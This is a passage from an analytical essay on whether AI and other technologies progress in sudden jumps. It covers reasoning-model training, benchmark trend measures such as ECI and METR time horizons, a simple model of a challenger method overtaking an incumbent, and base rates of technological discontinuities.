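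Kaplan's statement and Gundlach and colleagues' results mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023 and left out most work on data and everything that happens after pretraining, while Kaplan was writing about the capabilities of finished models, mostly more recent ones. The limit of 10^26 operations is more than 7,000 times the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. Anthropic's training runs could have grown a great deal and stayed below it, so the limit doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale.

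The growing advantage over the LSTM is also unlikely to have inflated Kaplan's view of recent progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months by comparing each new model with the methods behind a recent one. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the gain is about threefold. If the company tested the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, the gain might be 2.5-fold. Growing compute inflates the first figure only slightly because the methods compared are just a year apart. A company that had changed nothing since adopting the Transformer would measure no gain this way.

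Companies can also overstate algorithmic progress by counting some gains twice. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that his figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40% because they are harder to connect. If engineers then get the share back to 60%, that could count as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But they have only made the new hardware work as well as the old, and the growth in compute already includes that gain.

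Kaplan disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues mainly about what would happen if training runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because the largest past gains needed ever larger runs. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for training after pretraining. So in his view, a cap on total compute could slow progress even if a cap on single runs would not. Kaplan's evidence is more recent and comes from frontier models, but outsiders can't check it without the figures that Davidson asks companies to publish, such as how well each year's new methods perform with the previous year's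 compute.

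## Reasoning models: a change of training method and the trend after it

The later training that put Claude 3.7 Sonnet so far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably relied largely on a method that OpenAI had introduced publicly five months earlier. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers call such models reasoning models.

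With o1-preview, OpenAI changed how it trained and ran the model but, as far as outsiders know, kept the Transformer architecture. The case still tests the effect of a single change, in some ways better than Google Translate does, because OpenAI offered o1-preview alongside its predecessor, GPT-4o, in the same product, and other developers soon released pairs of models that share a base model and differ mainly in reasoning training.

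### How reasoning training works

Language models could solve problems step by step before o1, and prompting them to work this way often improved their answers. But pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and people seldom write down every false start and correction. Reasoning training instead rewards whatever steps lead to a right answer.

OpenAI published few details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version when it released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, each with a long chain of reasoning and a final answer. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others:

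advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody grades the individual steps. Over many problems, useful habits such as checking a result or trying another approach become more common, and the reasoning tends to get longer.

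The method needs problems of suitable difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts are right or all are wrong. It works best where a program can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming.

Each answer takes more computation when a model reasons first. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer generates about 50 times as much text as one that answers immediately. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning.

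### o1 against GPT-4o

In its announcement, OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-4o on the same tests. The table gives results for one attempt per question. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives contestants Elo ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1, before release |
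|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

These were very large gains in 2024, though newer models have largely solved such tests. Users at first got only o1-preview, and the full o1 followed in December. There was no jump for much everyday use. People who compared the answers preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. At launch it also couldn't browse the web or read uploaded files.

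These scores don't convert well into years, because each test covers only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and the curve's slope depends on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. Since many models took several of the tests, a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

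Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best non-reasoning models' scores on it rose by about 6.4 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The next table uses that rate to convert the gap between models with and without reasoning training into years. The DeepSeek models share a base model, as do the two versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

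| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) and o1-preview | 129.1 | 135.8 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |

The three results are surprisingly close, given that each score is uncertain by a few points. Reasoning training was worth about a year of progress when developers first applied it. The full o1 scored 142.7, about 8.4 points above the non-reasoning trend at its release, which put it 1.3 years ahead. All of these gains are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

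*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. On its own scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1 has 2.28. Within each generation of Meta's Llama models, which differ mainly in training compute, capability rose by an average of 0.168 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Therefore:

gain = exp((2.28 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21

By this estimate, OpenAI would have needed about 21 times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1 by pretraining alone. The figure ranges from 13 to 70 depending on which Llama generation the rate comes from. It also counts any other improvements OpenAI made between the two models as gains from reasoning, and leaves out the extra compute o1 uses for every answer. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training. Its capability was 2.09, lower than o1's and even the smaller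 o1-mini's.

### A jump or a faster trend?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that extending the trend from early September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The researchers deliberately chose the worst possible moment to forecast from, just before reasoning models appeared. Every model that advanced the frontier in the later period they checked was a reasoning model. The error was still small because a jump worth about a year of progress doesn't move capabilities very far from the trend within twelve months. A lasting change in pace matters more because its effect keeps growing.

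Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Across three of the measures (the ECI, METR's task lengths and a mathematics index), the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

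On the latest ECI trends, the reasoning line started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. It then rose by 14 points a year. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been, or nearly three years ahead. Roughly a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

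The slope before o1 is less certain than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, far longer than any model since. The best score rose by only 0.3 points in that time. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning models gained 11 points, not far below the later pace of 14 a year, though some of the later non-reasoning models may have learned from reasoning models' outputs. Much of the apparent change in slope therefore comes from one flat year after GPT-4, and that year may not have been flat, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points.

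This could explain why other analyses date the change too early for o1 to have caused it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, about five months before o1-preview. Epoch AI similarly found a 90% acceleration in the ECI starting in April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in METR's data starting in October. The method behind the spring date looks for a bend in the trend line. If the two parts of the line have to meet, a jump in September can make the bend appear in an earlier month. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

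Even if the change began with o1, it was less of a single change than the matched pairs suggest. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* points out that, within a few months, developers began to use more compute per answer, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

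### METR's time horizons

To measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, METR gives models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software, and uses the people's time as the measure of difficulty. For each model, it then fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The value of β determines how quickly success falls on longer tasks. With natural logarithms and a β of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

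*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time of the longest horizon at about 210 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had fallen to about 110 days (3.6 months) by November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour.

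An increase from 1 hour to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings, which would have taken about 33 months at the historical rate. It took at most 20 months, so METR's time horizon was at least 13 months ahead of the old trend. This figure is rough because the tasks changed.

Equal increases in time horizon also don't always reflect equal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. By the conversion formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 7 minutes and o1 about 46, so most of o1's gain fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. METR's graph therefore probably exaggerates o1's jump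 and understates how much progress sped up afterwards.

The longest horizons are hard to measure. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

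A larger doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier, so their horizons are bound to be shorter. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, which is harder to explain by messiness alone.

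### The plateau that did not arrive

The S-curve model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, from February 2026, treats METR's horizon as a product:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The base term stands for pretraining and ordinary later training, and models without reasoning have a reasoning term of zero. Each term grows faster at first, then slows and levels off. A product of such curves can look exponential for a long time, provided a new one starts to rise steeply as the previous one flattens. On this view, gains from reasoning masked a slowdown in base models as it began, and progress will stop unless another breakthrough follows.

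The researchers fitted their model to 15 frontier AI models, the last from November 2025. The fit put the turning point, where growth stops speeding up, at November 2024 for the base term and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast was almost the same as METR's until about July 3, 2026, after which theirs levelled off while METR's kept rising.

An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. Under the plateau forecast, the reasoning term could therefore at most double after June 2026, and the base term had less than a doubling left, so the horizon would stay below four times its June level. Growth should also have been slowing by autumn. But in November METR found that horizons were doubling nearly twice as fast as the historical rate. The test covers only the four months since the two forecasts diverged, but the evidence so far is clearly against the plateau.

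The researchers also fitted a simpler model, a single S-curve with its turning point in June 2025, which failed sooner. Horizons were probably around two hours at that point, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as about five hours. Yet the single S-curve had fit the past data best, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. That error is calculated on the horizons instead of their logarithms, so the few longest horizons dominate it, and the researchers warn that the comparison isn't rigorous.

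Cotra's own forecast shows how well extrapolating a trend could work. In January 2026, a trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's 24, though it comes from different tasks.

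The failed date doesn't refute the general idea behind the S-curves, because anyone can refit the model with a later turning point or say that another breakthrough has occurred. To be testable, the theory would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how soon progress should slow without one.

### One step exploited, or several?

The growth since 2024 could come from one invention that developers are still exploiting. At first they spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could increase it many times over without greatly raising the total cost. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had made progress somewhat faster but had not produced very large jumps, which fits gradual exploitation. If this is the whole explanation, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of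 training compute, because it can then grow only as fast as the total budget.

The alternative explanation is that recent gains came from a series of further inventions, such as better ways to check answers, generate problems or train models on long tasks. In that case, progress could stay fast even after spending on reinforcement learning stopped growing faster than the rest of the budget. The cleanest test would be to apply the 2024 training recipe to a 2026 base model with a 2026 budget. If the result came close to current models, exploitation of the 2024 recipe would explain most of the gain. Later inventions would explain any large shortfall. Only the AI companies could run this test at full scale.

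Outsiders can compare versions of a model with and without extended reasoning. The early pairs differed by about 6 or 7 ECI points. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version meant for quick answers, differed by 15. Instant scored 143.6, almost exactly what the earlier trend for non-reasoning models predicted for that date. This suggests that reasoning training has become much more effective while other improvements have continued at their earlier pace, though part of the gap may exist because Instant is a smaller model. The scores alone don't show whether better methods or just more compute widened the gap.

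If the gains since o1 come from exploiting its training method, they should appear mostly on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If models begin to improve as fast on those tasks as on programming, the original method is unlikely to be the only cause of the gains.

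The timing suggests that progress sped up more than once. A single change of slope would have produced a new constant rate, but METR's doubling time has continued to shrink. The ECI record is weaker evidence of the same pattern. Its best score rose by about 9 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by about 18 a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These endpoints exaggerate the contrast, since o1 was above the fitted line and GPT-5 Pro below it, and a single straight line still fits the whole period well. But the *TasteVal* scores and OpenAI's pretraining losses also changed pace between December 2025 and February 2026, and reasoning training can't directly cause faster progress in pretraining.

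AI may have caused part of this second acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment that METR made inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to AI research probably caused most of the increase. If so, reasoning models may have helped researchers find the next improvements sooner, including improvements to reasoning models, and the cause was neither o1's method alone nor a separate human breakthrough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

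## What the cases share and where they differ

Reasoning training was worth about a year of earlier progress when OpenAI first applied it, which is near the bottom of the range in the table. Hurricane forecasting gained 12 to 13 years, and the highest estimate for the Transformer is 21 years, though it is very uncertain. In the table, "wait" means the time from the first convincing results with a new method to its use in a product, and a dash means no figure is public.

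| Case | Old and new method | Metric and gain | Years of earlier progress | One change or a bundle | Wait before deployment | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 2012 | Gaussian mixtures; neural acoustic model | Word errors, down 23–32% | 2–7 | One component, several changes | 3 years | Microsoft, Google |
| Google Translate, 2016 | Phrase-based system; GNMT | BLEU, up 7 | 8–14 | Bundle | 2 years | Google |
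| Go, 2017 (research only) | Older programs; AlphaZero | Elo, up 3,200 on 2012 | 7–10 | Bundle | Never a product | Christiano (estimate) |
| Language models, 2017 | LSTM; Transformer | Training compute, 8–29 times less (77 extrapolated) | 4–21 | One architecture | 2–3 years to reach Search and Translate | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Airbnb search, 2018 | Decision trees; neural network | Bookings, no change at first, then a large gain | – | Bundle | 2 years | Airbnb |
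| Google Search, 2019 | Existing ranking; BERT added | – | – | One component | 1 year | Google |
| Google Translate, 2020 | GNMT; part-Transformer, cleaner data | BLEU, up 5 | 3–6 | Bundle | 3 years | Google |
| Stockfish, 2020 | Handwritten evaluation; NNUE | Elo, up 93 | 1–2 | One component | 2 years from shogi | Public tests |
| Meta recommendations, 2024 | Hand-made features; sequence model | Main engagement event, up 12.4% | – | Bundle | – | Meta |
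| o1-preview, 2024 | Language model; reasoning training added | ECI, up 6.7 | 1 | One method, more compute per answer | – | Epoch AI |
| Kuaishou's OneRec, 2025 | Chain of models; one generative model | Time in app, up 0.54–1.24% | About 1, at an assumed rate | Bundle | – | Kuaishou |
| Hurricane forecasts, 2025 | Physics-based models; WeatherNext Cyclones | Lead time, up 27 hours (track) and 40 (intensity) | 12–13 | Bundle | 3 years | Google DeepMind, then NHC |

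In the cases with public dates, the wait was one to three years. The new methods kept improving during that time, which is enough to produce a jump even without a sudden discovery.

### A challenger overtaking an incumbent

Suppose an incumbent improves by i points a year and a challenger improves faster, by c points a year. The challenger starts out worse, and at some date the two are equally good. The company switches d years later. By then the incumbent has gained another d × i points and the challenger another d × c, so the product jumps by

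jump = d × (c − i)

At the incumbent's rate of improvement, this is worth

years of progress = d × (c ÷ i − 1)

There is no elapsed time to subtract, because the formula compares the two methods on the same day.

In an invented example, the incumbent gains 0.5 points a year, the challenger gains 3, and the company switches a year and a half after the challenger overtakes the incumbent. By then the challenger leads by 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 points, so the product jumps by the equivalent of 7.5 years of progress at the incumbent's rate. Researchers who follow the best published result see no jump, only a faster rate of improvement after the challenger takes the lead, 3 points a year instead of 0.5.

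A slow incumbent makes the jump look large in years, mostly because we divide the jump by the incumbent's yearly gain. If the incumbent had gained only 0.25 points a year, the jump would be 4.125 points, which is only a tenth larger than before, but it would equal 16.5 years of progress instead of 7.5.

A longer wait makes the jump larger in points as well as in years. In the original example, every extra year adds 2.5 points, or five years of progress. Companies often wait because the new method is too slow or expensive to run, as Google Translate's neural system was before the TPU chips were ready. BERT also needed new hardware, and Google first used TPUs to serve search results when it launched BERT.

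A large jump can result from a long delay in switching as much as from a great invention, and the delay itself doesn't benefit users. If the company in the example had switched at the crossing, its product would have been just as good a year and a half later and better in the meantime.

The formula also shows how hard it is to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The challenger must have been improving 11 times as fast as the incumbent after a wait of one year, 6 times as fast after two years, and 3 times as fast after five.

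### Which cases fit the model

Google Translate in 2016 fits well. Academic neural systems caught up with Google's in 2015, so the neural method had at most about 15 months to build the 7-point lead that Google measured in March 2016. For that, c must be more than 6 points a year. On the public English-French test, the best single neural models improved by 5.9 points between 2015 and September 2016, which is between 3 and 8 points a year, depending on the month of the earlier result. The two ranges overlap, but Google also trained on much more data, which could explain part of the lead.

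Hurricane track forecasts fit the pattern too. Physics-based forecasts gained about 2.2 hours of lead time a year. If learned models drew level with them in 2022 or 2023, soon after the first ones appeared, they must have gained 11 to 16 hours a year to be 27 hours ahead in 2025. Intensity forecasts differ, because learned models were still behind on them until the new design appeared. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the same split between track and intensity in the centre's learned model, AIFS. A product that people judge on several measures can overtake the older one on each at a different time, and a company that needs it to be ahead on all of them will wait for the last.

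Neural speech recognition fits only if c is the challenger's rate near the crossing. Neural networks had lost to Gaussian mixtures in the 1990s, and Hinton and colleagues say the networks' main practical use after that was to supply extra inputs to Gaussian systems. Anyone who extended the trend from those years would probably have predicted that neural networks would never catch up.

Stockfish fits this pattern badly. The Chessprogramming wiki cites a report of July 16, 2020, that the version with NNUE already seemed stronger than the original, and the developers adopted it on August 6. To build a lead of 93 Elo in those three weeks, the network would have had to improve at a rate of more than 1,600 Elo a year, whereas Stockfish afterwards gained between 107 and 137 a year. The method had in effect already matured in shogi, and it passed the old evaluation within a couple of months after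 chess programmers began to train networks.

Stockfish's jump of 93 Elo would have been larger if the developers had switched evaluations three years later. They deleted the handwritten evaluation from the source code in August 2023, and *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of the engine's documentation, says it was about 250 Elo weaker than the new one by then. The jump would have been smaller than that, since the developers would have kept improving the old evaluation if they had still depended on it.

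Airbnb switched almost exactly at the crossing. Its first network to go live left bookings unchanged, as the model predicts when d is zero, and the gains came from later versions. But the old system had stopped improving, so i was close to zero and the formula for years gives no usable answer. The challenger also didn't improve on its own while the company waited. It did worse than the decision trees in offline tests at first, and improved only because Haldar and colleagues rebuilt the system.

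The remaining cases need a different explanation. In Go, DeepMind pulled ahead at the research frontier, where the line can only get steeper under the model. Its lead built up over two years, so it may be best described by a very high c, funded by a much larger budget. Reasoning training involves no crossing, because developers add it to an existing AI model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, about half the rough figure of 21 derived from benchmark scores.

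The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends more on the size of the training run than on the date. It grows by about 63% a year for developers whose compute grows fourfold a year, so such a developer would have gained about 2.7 times as much by switching two years later. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some new algorithms do worse than old ones in small experiments but better in large ones. A company with a small budget might then never do a training run large enough to benefit from them.

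The model also assumes that a product uses one method or the other, but some use both. Google's neural network for voice input had an error rate of 12.2% after extra training, and combining it with the Gaussian system lowered this to 11.8%. Airbnb fed the outputs of its trees into its network for a while. A company that combines methods can give users part of the new method's gains early, which leaves a smaller gain for the final switch.

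### Tuning, scope and preparation

The cases give only weak evidence that jumps are smaller in fields that have already had a lot of work. Chess and Go suggest this pattern, but Translate and weather forecasting don't fit it. Translate's old system was, in Lewis-Kraus's account, the work of hundreds of engineers over ten years, and physics-based weather models are older still, yet both fields saw jumps equal to around ten years or more of earlier progress. The jumps were much smaller for Stockfish and the Gaussian speech recognizers, which developers had also tuned very heavily.

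These cases differ more clearly in how fast the existing system was improving than in how much work had gone into it. Before the switch, Stockfish was still gaining more than 50 Elo a year, while Translate's progress had slowed and hurricane track forecasts were gaining about a day of lead time per decade. According to Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, a leading specialist at a preview of the model had written years earlier that track prediction might have reached its limits. A plateau like this may only reflect the limits of the current method, not of prediction itself, and it is hard to tell which until another method does better.

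Some of this pattern arises, though, because the same gain equals more years of progress where earlier progress was slower. Neural acoustic models removed 32% of the errors on Switchboard. According to Local 10, the AI cyclone model's five-day track errors in the 2026 season, its second in use, were up to 30% lower than those of the official forecasts through September 6. The two gains are nearly equal, but the speech gain equals 3.4 years of progress because errors had been falling by 11% a year, while the hurricane gain equals six to eight years because errors had been falling by only about 5% a year.

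Replacing a whole system seems to bring more years of progress than replacing one component. Google Translate in 2016 and the cyclone model are near the top of the range, while Stockfish and speech recognition are lower. Plausibly, the parts left in place limit the gain. Speech recognizers, for example, kept their old language models, and IBM later got its largest improvement from replacing those. But a handful of cases can't establish a rule, and the systems that developers replaced entirely were also the ones that had been improving slowly.

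Correcting an existing system can also be enough. With the correction that Maier-Gerber and colleagues added, AIFS forecast the wind speed and central pressure of storms about as well as the leading AI systems.

Each of these single changes needed supporting work. NNUE comes closest to a simple swap, since it ran on ordinary processors and affected only the evaluation. Even so, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* credits 15 contributors for the patch and thanks others for changes to the testing network. At first, users had to download the network separately and switch it on. The Translate team grew from three people to more than a hundred, and Wu and colleagues call details such as length normalization "essential" for good results on real data.

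In several cases the old system supplied much of the training data for its replacement. The old Translate had collected text for ten years, including translations contributed by enthusiastic users. Gaussian recognizers labelled the speech for the neural networks, the old Stockfish scored the training positions, and physics-based models produced the weather data. New ranking models at Airbnb learn from the logs of earlier ones. Having this data probably raised c considerably. A new system in a field with no established product would have had less to learn from and might have taken much longer to become competitive.

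Some of the preparation also carries over from one product to the next. Google designed its TPUs with speech in mind, and later used them for Translate, Search and cyclone forecasts. If the hardware already exists, companies should be able to switch sooner after the crossing, and the jumps should be smaller. BERT reached Search in one year, which fits this, but the Transformer still took three years to reach Translate.

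### What happened after the switch

In the model, the product keeps improving at the challenger's rate after the switch. Real products mostly improved faster for a while, but not as fast as the challenger had improved while overtaking the incumbent. Stockfish's faster improvement lasted less than two years. Language models have improved about twice as fast since o1 as before it, though further changes in training may have contributed.

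Speech recognition improved faster than before if we start from the first neural system on Switchboard, and slower if we start from the best Gaussian one. Translate gained 5 BLEU points in the four years after its switch, or 1.25 a year, compared with less than 0.9 a year before. The acceleration was modest, and almost all of it came from the 2020 rebuild. It is too early to judge the cyclone model.

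Airbnb's engineers expected the move to neural networks to give them access to a "vast treasure trove" of ideas from other companies' research. Several of those ideas had no effect on bookings, and Haldar and colleagues completely revised their strategy for improving the system. A new system makes much of its rapid progress early, while it has obvious faults to fix, so its rate of improvement when it replaces the old one probably overstates how fast it will improve afterward.

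### Accidents of the metric and of the choice of cases

The choice of metric can create a jump or hide one. Haldar and colleagues once trained a network to predict both which homes guests would book and which they would view for a long time. In the live test, long views rose sharply but bookings stayed the same. A company that cared about views would have counted this as one of its best launches. A scale with a ceiling can hide a jump, as when chess engines draw most of their games.

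Developers measured most of the gains in the table themselves, usually on tests they chose. The hurricane case has the best outside evidence. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* quotes NHC's finding that, for eastern Pacific tracks two to five days ahead, the model beat the official forecasts and every method that combines several models. A referee of Alet and colleagues' paper also tested the live forecasts independently and found that they predicted intensity better than existing models.

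The same referee pointed out a weakness in the paper's comparison, which counted a storm only if every model had made a forecast for it. A model that misses many storms but forecasts the rest well would look better than it should. The referee also asked for each model's hit rate.

The cases are far from a random sample. They were included because somebody called them breakthroughs or because a company published its results. AI Impacts (2015) similarly notes that it mostly investigated technologies that looked likely to have had a jump. When a challenger overtakes slowly and the company switches at once, the switch makes no headlines. Long waits and fast challengers may therefore be common in the table only because they make a switch noticeable.

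Google or its subsidiary DeepMind was involved in most of the cases. This may explain the reliance on special chips, since Google designs its own and serves hundreds of millions of people. Neural translation for smaller services ran well on a gaming graphics card.

The link between slowly improving systems and large jumps could also come from how companies choose when to switch. Airbnb's engineers tried neural networks after long runs of experiments on the old system had shown no effect, which made it a good moment for "sweeping changes". If other companies do the same, they mostly replace methods that have already stalled, and the past rate of improvement will be low in almost every case available to study.

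## How common jumps are, and the dispute over expecting them in AI

Famous cases can't show how often jumps happen. The most thorough attempt to count them, by AI Impacts, covers technology in general. AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have had jumps, some through a public bounty and some by searching the web for abrupt-looking graphs. It then examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

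AI Impacts found a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress in 20 of the 38 trends, and one equal to at least a century in 15. In 12 of those 15, the jump stood out clearly from a well-established earlier trend. These large, clear jumps happened about 0.001 times per trend per year, so someone following one trend for a hundred years would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing one. On average, they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded from the results that jumps are more common than they had first seemed, though still not very common.

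AI Impacts calls these figures a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump. But the figures could also leave out some jumps, because several trends cover only a short period and may have jumped outside it.

The sample leaves out a lot because AI Impacts had not finished examining about 50 of the suggestions and couldn't find data for many. Four of the ten events behind the large, clear jumps come from three measures of Atlantic crossing speed. Only two of the trends, image recognition and chess, concern AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress.

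Jumps were also far more common in some kinds of trend than in others:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
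| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Translation quality and forecast errors measure how well a product does its main job, so the third row is the closest match to deployed AI systems. Six trends are very few, but the pattern makes sense because engineers work hardest on a product's main job, while a feature like size can jump whenever somebody decides to build a very large ship.

### A less selective sample, and a problem with centuries

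*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, avoids much of the selection by starting from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list. Sempere read about each one and judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump. These are quick personal judgments. AI Impacts had studied seven technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps, and had confirmed jumps in only three. Sempere assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass a stricter test, which leaves 8% of technologies with a large, clear jump.

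The yearly rate of big jumps depends heavily on the starting date. The technologies that had a big jump took an average of 1,055 years to reach it from their first mention, or about 0.1% a year. If we count from no earlier than 1750 and leave out printing, the average is 88 years, or about 1% a year. For AI, Sempere guessed a 30% chance of a large, clear jump at some point, but admitted to having no principled method for the estimate.

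A century of progress is an odd measure for jumps in AI because the field improves so quickly. Before 1945, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight in a thousand years. The first nuclear weapon was more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 7,000 years. The efficiency of language-model training, by contrast, has been doubling about every 13 months. At that pace, ten years brings a 600-fold gain and a century brings a gain of nearly 10^28, which no invention could plausibly supply.

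The same is true of spending. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that a secret project with 10,000 times the budget of the largest AI projects of the time would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in compute. At the more recent growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, it would be about six years ahead. A change in AI could therefore be dramatic and still count as only a few years of progress, so the rate of 0.001 a year is a poor guide to how much warning people would get.

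### Christiano's case for smooth progress

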